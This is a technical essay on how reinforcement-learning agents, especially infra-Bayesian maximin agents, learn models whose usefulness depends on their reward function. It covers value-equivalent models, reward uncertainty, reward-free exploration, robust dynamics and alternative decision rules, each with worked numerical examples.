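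Suppose the room has 10 possible temperatures and the trolley 1,000 possible positions, so there are 10,000 states. For each action, a full table of transition probabilities has 100 million entries. If the temperature changes independently of the trolley, an agent whose reward depends only on temperature needs a table of only 100 entries. This small table predicts the temperature as accurately as the full one, but it contains no information about the trolley. An agent that kept separate tables for temperature and position would need 1,000,100 entries, about a hundredth as many as in the full table and ten thousand times as many as in the small one.

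Reinforcement learning researchers call the general form of such simplifications value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same expected immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. Such a model can make false predictions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, while the agent's model predicts a third state, worth 5, for certain. The expected value is 5 either way, so the agent plans correctly even though its prediction is always wrong. If the reward function changes so that the first two states are worth 0 and the third is still worth 5, the action is worth 0, but the model still gives it a value of 5.

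The more value functions a model has to match, the fewer incorrect models qualify. In this example, only the true probabilities match both the old values and the new ones. In general, a distribution over n states has n − 1 free probabilities, so matching n − 1 suitably independent value functions determines it. A designer can therefore compromise by listing the rewards the agent may plausibly have later and requiring a model that is accurate for all of them. A broader list requires more memory and data, and a goal that isn't on the list may require learning from scratch.

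For limited agents, this is a good answer to the demand that what an agent learns should always remain useful when its goal changes. Appel and Kosoy's surrogate hypotheses for robust Markov decision processes similarly keep only what matters for reward, though they serve to prove a regret bound rather than to save memory. But limited memory affects Bayesians and maximin agents alike, and it can't explain why the infra-Bayesian update removed B after one round, since an agent with unlimited memory would have made the same update. The value-equivalent model leaves out the trolley to save space, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent had already formed a hypothesis about the trolley and then gave it no weight.

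### An agent unsure of its own reward function

So far the agent has always known its present reward function. In value learning, an agent starts out unsure what people want and has to learn it, so it must have beliefs about the reward function itself.

In a forum discussion, a reader new to infra-Bayesianism asked whether the theory could handle an unknown reward function. One could treat the reward function as part of the environment, so that nature picks the worst one still possible. The reader feared that the agent might then regard learning as pointless, because nature would give it the worst reward function anyway, and more knowledge could only rule out the good ones.

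A small example shows when that fear is justified. Suppose action X is worth 1 under reward function r₁ and 0 under r₂, and action Y is the reverse. If nature's choice of reward function can't depend on the result of a coin toss, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose its action. It can also ask a person which function is right, which reduces its reward by 0.1. If the answer is always correct, asking and acting on the answer guarantees 0.9. Learning raises the guarantee because the agent can choose the action that fits the answer. If the answer is correct only with probability q, asking guarantees q − 0.1, which is better than the coin toss if q is above 0.6. An agent whose hypothesis allows people to answer in any way at all will not ask.

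The fear is also justified if the set contains a third function, r₃, under which both actions are worth 0. The agent's worst case is then at most 0 if it doesn't ask and at most −0.1 if it does, so it doesn't ask, however useful the answer would be under r₁ and r₂. Putting prior weights on the reward functions solves this problem. With weights of 0.45 on r₁, 0.45 on r₂ and 0.1 on r₃, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and not asking is worth 0.45, so the agent asks.

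The choice between a set and a prior also matters for the trolley. Suppose the agent guesses both temperature and position but doesn't know which guess determines its reward. If it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, A and B each guarantee 0.45, and both keep their weight after the first observation. If nature may choose the reward function within each hypothesis, neither A nor B guarantees anything, and both get a multiplier of 0. The agent would then need a further hypothesis that combined the two constraints. Uncertainty about the goal can therefore preserve knowledge that the agent would discard if its goal were fixed, but this depends on how the agent represents the uncertainty.

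Another difficulty is that taking a minimum over reward functions requires a common zero point. Suppose one adds 1 to every reward under r₁. The difference in value between the two actions stays the same under each function, so a Bayesian with a prior over r₁ and r₂ would choose as before. But X is now worth 2 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, while Y is worth 1 under both, so the maximin choice changes from a coin toss to Y, as if only r₂ mattered. With a single known reward function, adding a constant doesn't change the choice. With several candidates, someone has to decide what counts as equally bad under each, and observing people's choices won't reveal this.

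Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the reward function that makes a maximin agent behave well may look strange to people. For example, the coin described earlier lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. People who regard it as roughly fair might want the agent to choose a bet that pays 1 on heads over a guaranteed reward of 0.4. The agent values that bet at only 0.2, so they would have to raise the reward for heads above 2 to make it bet. If the agent then showed them its reward function to check, they would see a number that didn't match how much they valued the outcome. The participant considered this an obstacle to methods in which people reflect on what the agent has learned about their values and correct it.

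The algorithm in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) is an example of the robust approach. It represents the agent's uncertainty about the reward function without task-specific safety information, and uses that uncertainty to construct a robust policy. The paper tests whether an agent can discover caution for itself, using a sequence of tasks in which the cautious behaviour becomes less and less obvious. It does not test whether the agent's knowledge still applies when its goal changes.

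Kosoy's earlier paper *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) considers rewards that the agent may never perceive, as when a woman in Dominica donates money to save someone's life in Africa and never sees the result. Such rewards can prevent learning even when no action is irreversible. In a simple case, two states look identical, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. Under one hypothesis, action X leads to the valuable state and action Y to the worthless one, and under the other hypothesis the reverse is true. The agent cannot tell from its observations which hypothesis is true. If the two are equally likely, every policy earns on average 1/2 less in every round than an agent that knew the truth.

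Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history makes the regret disappear. Each action then earns 1/2, and every policy has the same expected total as before, but the benchmark agent now has to evaluate rewards as if it didn't know which state was valuable. Kosoy therefore argues that regret analysis has to use the hidden reward itself. A maximin agent could remove the regret in another way, by putting both possibilities into one hypothesis. Tossing a coin that nature can't foresee then guarantees 1/2 per round, which is the best possible guarantee. The agent meets this benchmark without learning anything about which state is valuable.

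Kosoy's own solution restricts the reward function. She defines states by what the agent would observe if it interacted with them in various ways, so two states that no experiment could distinguish count as one. A reward function on these states must be continuous and must give a random mixture of two states the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment it began.

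In one of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. Even if it can see the whole situation, it doesn't know its reward until it weighs a ball. Experiments can also do damage. In another example, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to check the result sends the machinery into chaotic motion that ruins it. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, and it usually can't see what it is being rewarded for.

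Kosoy's regret bound for this setting applies to a Bayesian agent that can observe the state but has to learn both the transition rules and the reward function. It assumes that there are no traps and that the experiments have a bounded expected length. Over long horizons, the main term depends on the complexity of the class of possible reward functions, but not on the complexity of the class of possible transition rules. The transition rules affect only a smaller term, which Kosoy warns may still be important in practice because realistic models can have exponentially many states. A Bayesian agent's learning guarantee can therefore also depend heavily on the reward function, even though the agent computes its posterior by ordinary conditioning.

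## Learning models without a reward function

A forecaster that only predicts does not need a reward function. If such a forecaster could learn sets of models, an agent could use it to learn about the world first and add its goals afterwards. This would answer much of the objection that learning should not depend so strongly on reward. Several constructions separate learning from reward at least partly, but none provides everything a maximin agent needs.

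### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a forecaster that sees an endless sequence of observations and, after each one, gives a probability distribution over all future observations. An incomplete model is a hypothesis that consists of a convex set of distributions over such sequences and involves no actions. If the observations are digits, one example is the set of all distributions under which every second digit repeats the one before it.

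The forecaster starts with a countable list of incomplete models. Kosoy proves that, with probability 1, its forecasts converge to every model on the list that is true. In the example, the forecast probability that the second digit of a pair copies the first tends to 1, whatever produces the first digits, even if the environment chooses them in response to the forecasts.

A forecast converges to a model when the distance between the forecast and the nearest distribution the model still allows shrinks to zero. Kosoy measures this distance by comparing expected values of quantities that vary gradually from one sequence to another. The designer chooses how much weight to give differences in the distant future, which roughly determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable.

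The forecasts converge to all the true models at once, so they also combine those models. In the earlier card example, a forecast that satisfies both the colour and the shape hypothesis gives the highest probability to "red circle", so an agent that bets on the most probable card will choose it without needing a third hypothesis.

To produce these forecasts, Kosoy sets up a market in which gamblers bet against the forecaster. Every bet breaks even on average if the forecast is right. For each incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that make money on average if the model is true and the forecast lies outside it. At each step, the forecaster chooses a forecast at which the gamblers as a group cannot gain, whatever happens next.

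Suppose a coin lands heads with probability at least 0.8 under one model and at most 0.6 under another. The forecast p is also the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads. The first gambler buys 0.8 − p tickets if p is below 0.8, and the second sells p − 0.6 tickets if p is above 0.6. At p = 0.7, one buys 0.1 tickets and the other sells 0.1, so together they break even however the coin lands. If the true probability of heads is 0.85, the first gambler gains 0.015 per toss on average and the second loses as much. Each gambler has a limited budget, so the second gambler's bets eventually shrink and the price rises towards 0.8.

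If the bets vary continuously with the forecast, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable forecast exists. The group never makes a profit and each gambler can lose only a limited amount, so no gambler can win without limit. As in the earlier prediction market, this means the forecasts can't keep missing a true model by some fixed margin, because that model's gambler would then do so. To make this argument work, Kosoy has the gamblers bet only when their expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of what they risk, and wait until earlier bets are nearly settled before placing new ones.

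Kosoy adapted the method from Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by finding prices that traders cannot exploit. In Kosoy's version, gamblers bet on random observations instead of statements with fixed answers. Appel and Kosoy had to add a pessimistic bettor and an exploration rule before an agent could act on such a market's forecasts.

Kosoy's theorem covers no actions and gives no rate of convergence. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, supplies a rate for binary sequences. Here an incomplete model consists of a computable lower and upper bound on the probability that the next digit is 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the forecast to this interval at step t. If the model is true, then

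expected sum of dₜ² over all time ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy that moves each forecast to the nearest point of the interval. The predictor is a mixture of hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle, the idealised device that Chiang and Wyeth also used. The oracle makes the corrected copy one of these hypotheses, so the copy's total logarithmic score can be at most K + C bits better than the predictor's. Suppose the interval runs from 0.9 to 1 and the forecast is 0.6. If the model is true, moving the forecast to 0.9 improves the score by at least 0.33 bits on average. With K + C = 100, the forecast can therefore be 0.6 or lower in at most about 306 steps on average, over an infinite sequence.

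This result covers claims such as "at least 0.9", which Chiang and Wyeth's experts could not express. Not every very general predictor achieves it. Kusum cites a sequence, constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which each digit in an even position repeats the one before it. Ordinary Solomonoff induction nevertheless keeps returning to forecasts that fall short of certainty by a fixed margin. Kusum's guarantee requires the oracle, which a computer can approximate only in the limit, with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

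### Environments built from laws

An agent that acts can also combine partial models into complete ones. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) describes each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law is a deterministic rule that predicts some features from the history and the agent's action, and makes no prediction about the rest. A set of laws defines an environment if it is complete, meaning that in every situation each feature is predicted by at least one law, and coherent, meaning that no two laws ever contradict each other.

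For example, suppose an observation consists of 20 switches, each permanently on or off. There are 2²⁰ possible environments, or just over a million, but 40 laws, two for each switch, can generate them all. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that uses that law. Sunehag and Hutter require coherence because, if an environment could follow a law at some times and break it at others, a contradiction would rule out particular environments but not the law itself.

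Their agent is an optimist. Among the environments that fit its history, it picks the one that promises the most reward and follows the best policy for it. If the observations match, the agent gets the reward it hoped for, and since the true environment is also on its list, it could not have done better. If they do not match, it discards at least one law. The value of its policy is therefore within ε of the best possible value at all but at most

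(number of laws − l) · ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps, where γ is the discount factor, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and l is the smallest number of laws that define an environment.

With 20 switches, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 921 steps. If the agent treated each environment as a separate hypothesis, the bound would be about 48 million steps. Both bounds are far too high for this example, where observing the switches once would identify the environment, but the laws can also describe features that depend on the history. The best possible value is always measured from the agent's current situation, so the bound does not rule out an early mistake that cannot be undone.

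Whether an observation contradicts a law doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If the goal changed, the agent could keep the laws it hasn't ruled out, except those about the reward. But its goal still determines which laws it tests. If no environment it still considers possible has much reward behind a certain door, the agent never opens that door and never rules out false laws about the room behind it.

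Sunehag and Hutter defend this behaviour. They argue that if one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to try the first, however uncertain its value is. That is right for an agent whose goal will never change. But if the values might later be reversed, trying the first option now could be sensible, because what the agent learns may be useful then.

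Laws also leave less unspecified than infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. An infra-Bayesian agent can predict a room's temperature and accept that anything may happen to the trolley in it. Under Sunehag and Hutter's definition, the agent has no environment until some law predicts the trolley. A deterministic law also can't express that the trolley is on the left with probability at least 0.9, because a single exception would refute the law.

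### Adding hypotheses over time

*Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) proposes an agent that starts with a small set of explicit theories and has a process for generating new ones. This process represents the agent's implicit beliefs about all the theories it has not yet formulated.

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter give a rule for when an agent should add a hypothesis from a countable list. The agent counts the steps at which its current hypotheses disagree about the value of the action it takes. It adds the next hypothesis when this count is below a threshold N(t), which grows without limit as the number of steps t increases. If the environment is deterministic and the agent cares only about its immediate reward, a version of the rule that also limits the number of hypotheses to about N(t) keeps the agent to at most N(t) + C errors by step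 t, where C is the number of steps before the agent adds the true environment.

A faster-growing budget lets the true environment join sooner but allows more errors. Suppose the true environment is number 500 on the list. With a budget of √t, it cannot join until about step 250,000, and the agent may make an error at every step until then. With a budget of t^0.9, it could join after about 1,000 steps, but by step 1,000,000 the budget allows about 250,000 errors, compared with 1,000 for √t.

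Reward affects this rule too, because the agent counts disagreements about value. If reward depends only on temperature, two hypotheses do not count as disagreeing just because they make opposite predictions about the trolley. For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter do not bound how long a new hypothesis can keep the agent unsure, so they have no guarantee that the average number of errors goes to zero.

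### Exploring before the reward is known

An agent that must be ready for any goal has to collect data that its present goal would not lead it to collect. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. First the agent acts in an unknown Markov decision process for some episodes and records the transitions, without receiving any reward. Then it is given a reward function and has to use only those records to compute a policy whose value is within ε of the best. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that has to perform dozens of tasks and a regulator who chooses new safety criteria after the data have been collected.

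The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It changes these policies so that they choose a random action on arrival.
3. It repeatedly picks one of the policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens.
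4. It estimates the transition probabilities from the records, and plans with them whenever it receives a reward function.

The agent thus still uses reward functions to explore, but it invents them to cover the whole environment.

Some states may be almost impossible to reach. The agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy has at most an ε/(2SH²) probability of reaching it at that step, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. There are SH state-step pairs, and each visit can affect at most H units of reward, so ignoring these cases changes a policy's value by at most ε/2 in total.

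With A actions, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the numbers of episodes compare as follows:

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Learn a good policy for one reward function known in advance | S A H² / ε² |
| Prepare for every reward function, lower bound for any algorithm | S² A H² / ε² |
| Prepare for every reward function, algorithm of Jin and colleagues | S² A H⁵ / ε² |

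Preparing for every reward function therefore takes at least S times as much data as learning for one, or 100 times as much with 100 states. As with value-equivalent models, a single reward function requires only one average value for each state and action, while preparing for all of them requires all S − 1 free probabilities of the next state. Ignoring episode length, exploring once takes less data than learning separately for each reward function when there are more than about S of them.

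Learning requires less exploration when there is a finite list of possible reward functions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues for N reward functions, where the extra factor is the logarithm of N. With 100 states and 1,000 possible reward functions, that factor is about 7 instead of 100. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) give an algorithm for such lists that works over a wider range of ε than an earlier method that needs the least exploration possible. They also prove a tight lower bound for arbitrary reward functions, so no algorithm can avoid the extra exploration in that case.

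The extra factor depends on how the environment is described. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that there is no extra factor in linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action.

### Changed dynamics

Jin and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities stay the same after exploration. A robust agent has to plan for a set of transition kernels, some of which may lead to states that it could never reach while exploring.

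Suppose that in training a robot always moves from room A to room B, where it earns 1. The robust problem lets nature redirect up to 0.1 of this probability to room C, where one lever pays 1 and another pays 0. If the robot knew which lever was right, it could guarantee 1. Since it has never seen room C, the best it can do is toss a coin between the levers, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.95. More training data would not help, because the robot never reaches room C in training. For the same reason, it can ignore room C if it only has to do well under the training kernel.

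Nature's choices here form a ball in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) finds that robust learning from interaction is fundamentally hard for such sets without further assumptions. Learning without a reward function is at least as hard as learning with a known one, because it has to prepare for every reward function that might be given later.

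An agent that can visit every relevant state while exploring can combine the two methods. It can centre the ball on its estimated kernel and solve the robust Bellman equation for each new reward function. If the estimated centre is within η of the true one in total variation distance, the lower expectation of any quantity between 0 and V changes by at most ηV. This assumes the agent knows the radius of the ball.

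Zero-shot methods aim to avoid even the planning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as performing optimally for any reward function given at test time, with no further training, planning or fine-tuning. A leading method, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, learns two functions F and B, called forward-backward representations. Their product approximates how often, with discounting, the agent will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s:

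expected discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

The vector z labels a policy. Multiplying both sides by r(s′) and summing over all s′ gives the action's value, F(s, a, z) · (sum over s′ of B(s′) r(s′)). Given a reward function, the agent sets z equal to the sum in parentheses and takes the action with the highest value. Like successor features, this method relies on values being linear in the reward under a single kernel, so it does not give the worst case over a set of kernels.

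*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) reports that plain forward-backward representations fail to generalise when the layout or the transition rules change without the agent being told. It introduces two belief-based versions that beat the baselines in two environments with 30 sets of dynamics for training and 20 unseen ones for testing, and in a third with 16 for training and 4 for testing. These agents adapt to the dynamics they are in, but they have no guarantee of how well they perform under the worst dynamics in a set.

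The choice of what to represent also depends on reward. Vectors of limited length cannot capture every reward function, and according to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the best features depend on a prior over the tasks the agent may later face.

### From forecasts to maximin decisions

A forecaster can be accurate about every true hypothesis and still leave an agent unprepared for a new goal. A hypothesis about one machine covers only the rounds in which the agent uses that machine. Under the earlier accuracy bound of 12.2, the forecast for a machine that shows a green light with probability at least 0.8 could stay at 0.3 for 89 uses. If an agent began to earn a reward for green lights after using the machine 50 times, the forecast could still be 0.3, and the agent might wrongly avoid the machine.

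Trying every action often enough solves this problem. But a forecast is still a single distribution, and no single distribution gives the maximin choices under every reward function, as the earlier example of one coin and two reward functions shows. The agent therefore has to keep the hypotheses themselves and take the minimum once it knows the reward function.

An agent can discard inaccurate hypotheses without a reward function, but it may not learn from exploration which of the remaining ones to rely on. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, both hypotheses about p remain if nature chooses 0.7 throughout the exploration phase. If the agent then receives its reward function and has to commit to a policy, it can't match both hypotheses' guarantees. It has to take the risky action every time to earn the narrower hypothesis's guarantee of 2.17 at p = 0.6, but then it earns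 less than the wider hypothesis's guarantee of 2.0 if nature switches to 0.5. To meet both guarantees in the long run, the agent has to keep observing nature's choices after it knows its reward function.

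## Other decision rules for sets of models

Every agent so far handles ambiguity by taking a minimum. The dependence on the reward function might come from that minimum or from ambiguity itself. If it comes from the minimum, a less pessimistic rule could remove it. The best-known alternatives to maximin are minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and E-admissibility. All four rules pick the option with the highest expected reward when the set contains a single distribution, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note for maximin and E-admissibility.

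### Four rules and three bets

Bradley compares such rules using three options in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. The probability p that a coin lands heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Reward on heads | Reward on tails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | −5 | 15p − 5 |
| Bet on tails | −5 | 10 | 10 − 15p |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An option's regret at a given p is the highest expected reward of any available option minus the option's own expected reward. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The benchmark is therefore the best option for the actual p, whereas Appel and Kosoy use the maximin value.

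Hurwicz's rule gives weight t to an option's highest expected reward and weight 1 − t to its lowest, so maximin is the case t = 0. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the rule in 1951 in a series of short notes about making choices with very little evidence.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which accepts an option if it is the best available option under at least one distribution in the set. The rule can accept several options without ranking them.

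| Available options | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, t = 1/2 | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no bet | No bet | Heads | Heads | Both |
| Tails, no bet | No bet | Tails | Tails | Both |
| All three | No bet | No bet | Heads or tails | Heads and tails |

If the agent can only bet on heads or not bet, betting has a regret of at most 5, when tails is certain, while not betting has a regret of up to 10. Once it can also bet on tails, either bet has a regret of up to 15, so not betting has the smallest maximum regret. Adding the bet on tails makes the agent give up the bet on heads, even though it doesn't take the bet on tails. E-admissibility rejects not betting when all three options are available, because at every p at least one of the two bets is worth at least 2.5.

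These results assume that the agent can't randomise. If it could choose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin of its own, its expected payoff would be 2.5 whatever p is, and a maximin agent would toss the coin.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example in which the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin picks a sure reward of 2.35. E-admissibility rejects it because at every probability in that range some other option has a higher expected reward. A weaker rule called maximality keeps it because no single option is better across the whole range. Here too, randomising removes the conflict between maximin and E-admissibility. One of the other options gives 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another gives 0 on heads and 4 on tails. Choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 guarantees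 an expected reward of 2.4. This mixture is also a best choice when the probability of heads is 40%, the least favourable value, so it is both maximin and E-admissible.

Bradley raises a stronger objection to maximin. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays 1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and 0.01 otherwise. Maximin picks the second bet because it guarantees 0.01 and the first guarantees nothing, even though at p = 0.77 the first is worth 0.77 and the second about 0.08. Minimax regret picks the first, whose regret is never more than 0.01. E-admissibility accepts both. A guaranteed 0.01 seems a poor reason to accept a bet that is much worse at most values of p. Bradley finds no rule entirely satisfactory, and recommends only that an agent reject options that are worse than some alternative according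 to every distribution it considers.

### How reward enters each rule

Any rule that gives every reward a value without reducing the set to a single distribution must depend on the reward function to some extent. Suppose a rule values a sure reward at its face value, never gives a larger reward a lower value, and values the sum of two rewards at the sum of their values. If there are finitely many outcomes, the value of a reward of 1 on one outcome and 0 on the others acts as that outcome's probability, and the rule computes expected rewards under these same probabilities for every reward function. A non-Bayesian rule must therefore break at least one of these conditions. Maximin breaks the third because lower expectations are superadditive.

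Under Hurwicz's rule, too, the distribution used to value a reward function usually depends on that function. An exception occurs when the rule weights the best and worst cases equally and the credal set is a line segment, as it is for a coin or Ellsberg's urn. One end of the segment then gives the highest expected reward and the other the lowest, so their average is the expected reward at the midpoint. The agent therefore values every reward function with the midpoint distribution, as a Bayesian would. It no longer avoids ambiguity in the urn, since the midpoint has equal numbers of black and yellow balls.

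The exception does not hold with three possible outcomes and total ignorance. A reward of 1 on any one outcome has an expected value anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the model, so the rule values it at 1/2. The three values sum to 3/2, but a reward of 1 on every outcome is worth exactly 1. No probabilities could produce these values, even though the rule weights the worst and best cases equally.

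Minimax regret depends on the reward function differently from maximin. In Bradley's example, suppose the agent receives an extra 10 whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it does. The bet on tails now pays 5 on heads and 10 on tails, so the maximin choice changes from "no bet" to the bet on tails. The minimax regret choice is still "no bet", because the extra reward raises every option's value by the same amount at each p and so cancels when regret is calculated.

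In Ellsberg's urn, the reward for a yellow ball determined whether a maximin agent should bet on red or black after updating on "not yellow". A minimax-regret agent can ignore that reward because no bet can change it. Its best plan is to toss a coin between red and black, which limits its regret to 1/6 whether the urn has no black balls or no yellow ones.

If the agent conditioned each distribution separately, it would still depart from this plan and bet on black with probability 1/4. The announcement was three times as likely with the urn without yellow balls as with the urn without black ones, but the two urns would count equally. If the agent instead multiplies each urn's regret by the announcement's probability under that urn, it sticks to 1/2. It then needs the reward function for branches that did not occur only if its choices there could have caused regret. However, its plan is the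 same for both of Ellsberg's pairs of bets, so it doesn't reproduce the choices that motivated credal sets.

E-admissibility separates belief from reward most cleanly. The agent uses each distribution as a Bayesian would, and conditioning a distribution never changes the ranking of red against black under it. After the agent learns "not yellow", both bets are admissible, whatever yellow pays. But the rule leaves the choice between them open, which can cost the agent money.

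Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and an agent is offered two bets that cost 0.4 each. The first pays 1 on heads and the second pays 1 on tails. Refusing the first bet is admissible because p might be 0.3, and refusing the second is admissible because p might be 0.7. Refusing both is not admissible, because together the bets cost 0.8 and are certain to pay 1. An agent that makes its decisions one at a time must therefore remember which distributions its earlier choices relied on.

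Levi himself proposed using maximin to choose among the admissible options. This makes the choice depend on the worst case again, and it has the odd effect that an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice between two others. Bradley considers an option that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and another that always pays 3. If the probability p of heads is unknown, both are admissible and maximin picks the sure 3. If the agent is also offered an option that pays −1 on heads and 8 on tails, the sure 3 is no longer best at any p, so it becomes inadmissible, and maximin picks the option that pays 10 on heads from the remaining two.

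### Minimax regret as maximin with an altered belief

Kosoy observed that minimax regret is a special case of maximin if one allows a more general kind of belief. The infradistributions that an infra-Bayesian agent already uses make this easy to see. If V*(μ) is the highest expected reward that any policy achieves in environment μ, minimising the largest regret means choosing π to

maximise the min over μ of [V(π, μ) − V*(μ)].

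This is the value of a set of pairs (m, b) in which each environment has the constant b = −V*(μ). Adding one large number to all the constants makes them non-negative and doesn't affect the choice. In Bradley's example, the constant is −10 at p = 0 and p = 1 but −2.5 at p = 1/2, because an agent that knew the coin was fair could expect only 2.5. Either bet has a worst case of −15 and not betting has a worst case of −10, so the agent doesn't bet. If the agent can't bet on tails, the constant at p = 0 rises to 0, the bet on heads has a worst case of −5, and the agent takes it.

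The rewriting therefore makes the belief depend on the reward function. To reuse the altered belief for a new goal, or even a new list of options, an agent would have to recompute every constant.

Hurwicz's rule reduces to maximin in a similar way. Mixing every model in the set with the model most favourable to the best option, which gets weight t, produces a narrower set. If t = 1/2 and the favourable model is p = 1, the mixtures run from p = 0.5 to p = 1, and the bet on heads guarantees 2.5, its value under Hurwicz's rule. But the narrower set depends on the reward function, because the favourable model does.

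Kosoy made the point about regret in terms of long-run performance. A belief can encode a target f(μ) for each environment μ, which the agent's expected reward in μ must reach in the limit of a long horizon. For minimax regret, the target is a fixed amount below the best achievable reward. It could also be the reward of some existing policy. Kosoy took this breadth as a reason to treat maximin as natural, but conceded that a framework that can express almost any demand imposes few constraints. The agent's behavior then depends largely on the choice of target, and the formalism can't determine which target an agent ought to have.

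### A test by learnability

Kosoy has also proposed comparing decision rules by whether an agent can satisfy them when it has to learn. The usual axioms for decision rules, such as Savage's or Gilboa and Schmeidler's, concern the consistency of preferences. As far as Kosoy knows, no axiomatic decision theory has used learnability as a criterion.

The test starts with a hypothesis H that assigns to every policy a credal set over infinite histories. If we pick a time step at random, with nearer steps more likely according to a discount factor γ, and look at the next k steps, H gives a credal set H(π, γ) over these k-step stretches for each policy π. A decision rule is a continuous function D that assigns a number to every credal set over stretches, and the agent tries to maximize D(H(π, γ)). For maximin with a reward function r on stretches, D is the lowest expected value of r over the distributions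 in the credal set.

A class of hypotheses is learnable under D if the agent can choose one policy for each γ, without knowing which hypothesis is true, such that for every H in the class

[the highest D(H(π, γ)) over all π] − D(H(π_γ, γ)) → 0 as γ → 1,

where π_γ is the chosen policy. Kosoy requires this for some natural classes, such as robust decision processes with finitely many states that are communicating, which roughly means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.

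| Rule D | Learnable for these classes? |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected reward (maximin) | Yes |
| Hurwicz's rule, for any t from 0 to 1 and one reward function | Yes |
| Any rule that never gives a larger set a lower value | Apparently |
| Lowest expected r₁ plus lowest expected r₂ | Not in general |
| Lowest expected r plus a rule that never gives a larger set a lower value | Not in general |

Kosoy considers the rules in the third row uninteresting, because an agent that uses one can assume that nature is on its side.

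An example shows how the fourth rule fails. In each round an agent uses machine X or machine Y, which give out red and blue tokens. It values a policy at the lowest average number of red tokens plus the lowest average number of blue tokens, even if the two minimums come from different models. Under hypothesis A, X gives one token whose colour nature chooses, and Y gives 0.3 of each colour on average. Always using X is then worth 0 + 0 = 0, and always using Y is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Under hypothesis B, X always gives a red token, and Y gives on average anywhere from 0 to 0.3 of each colour. Always using X is then worth 1 + 0 = 1, and always using Y is worth 0 + 0 = 0.

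Suppose X in fact always gives red and Y always gives 0.3 of each colour. Both hypotheses are true, so no amount of data can rule out either. Let q be the share of rounds in which the agent uses X.

- Under A, the agent's policy is worth at most 0.6 − 0.3q. It gets only 0.3(1 − q) blue tokens per round here, and it would get at most 0.3 red ones if X always paid blue.
- Under B, the policy is worth at most 0.6 + 0.4q, the total number of tokens it gets per round.

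The value approaches its best of 0.6 under A only if q is close to 0, and its best of 1 under B only if q is close to 1, so no policy can approach both. If the agent instead takes the minimum of the total number of tokens, X guarantees 1 under both hypotheses, so there is no conflict.

This matters for whether an agent can make its learning less dependent on its goal. Adding separate worst cases for red and blue tokens is the same shortcut as adding up stored worst-case totals, which gave poor estimates for the coin bet. Kosoy's result is also a reason not to use this sum as a decision rule, because an agent that does so can't learn even simple problems.

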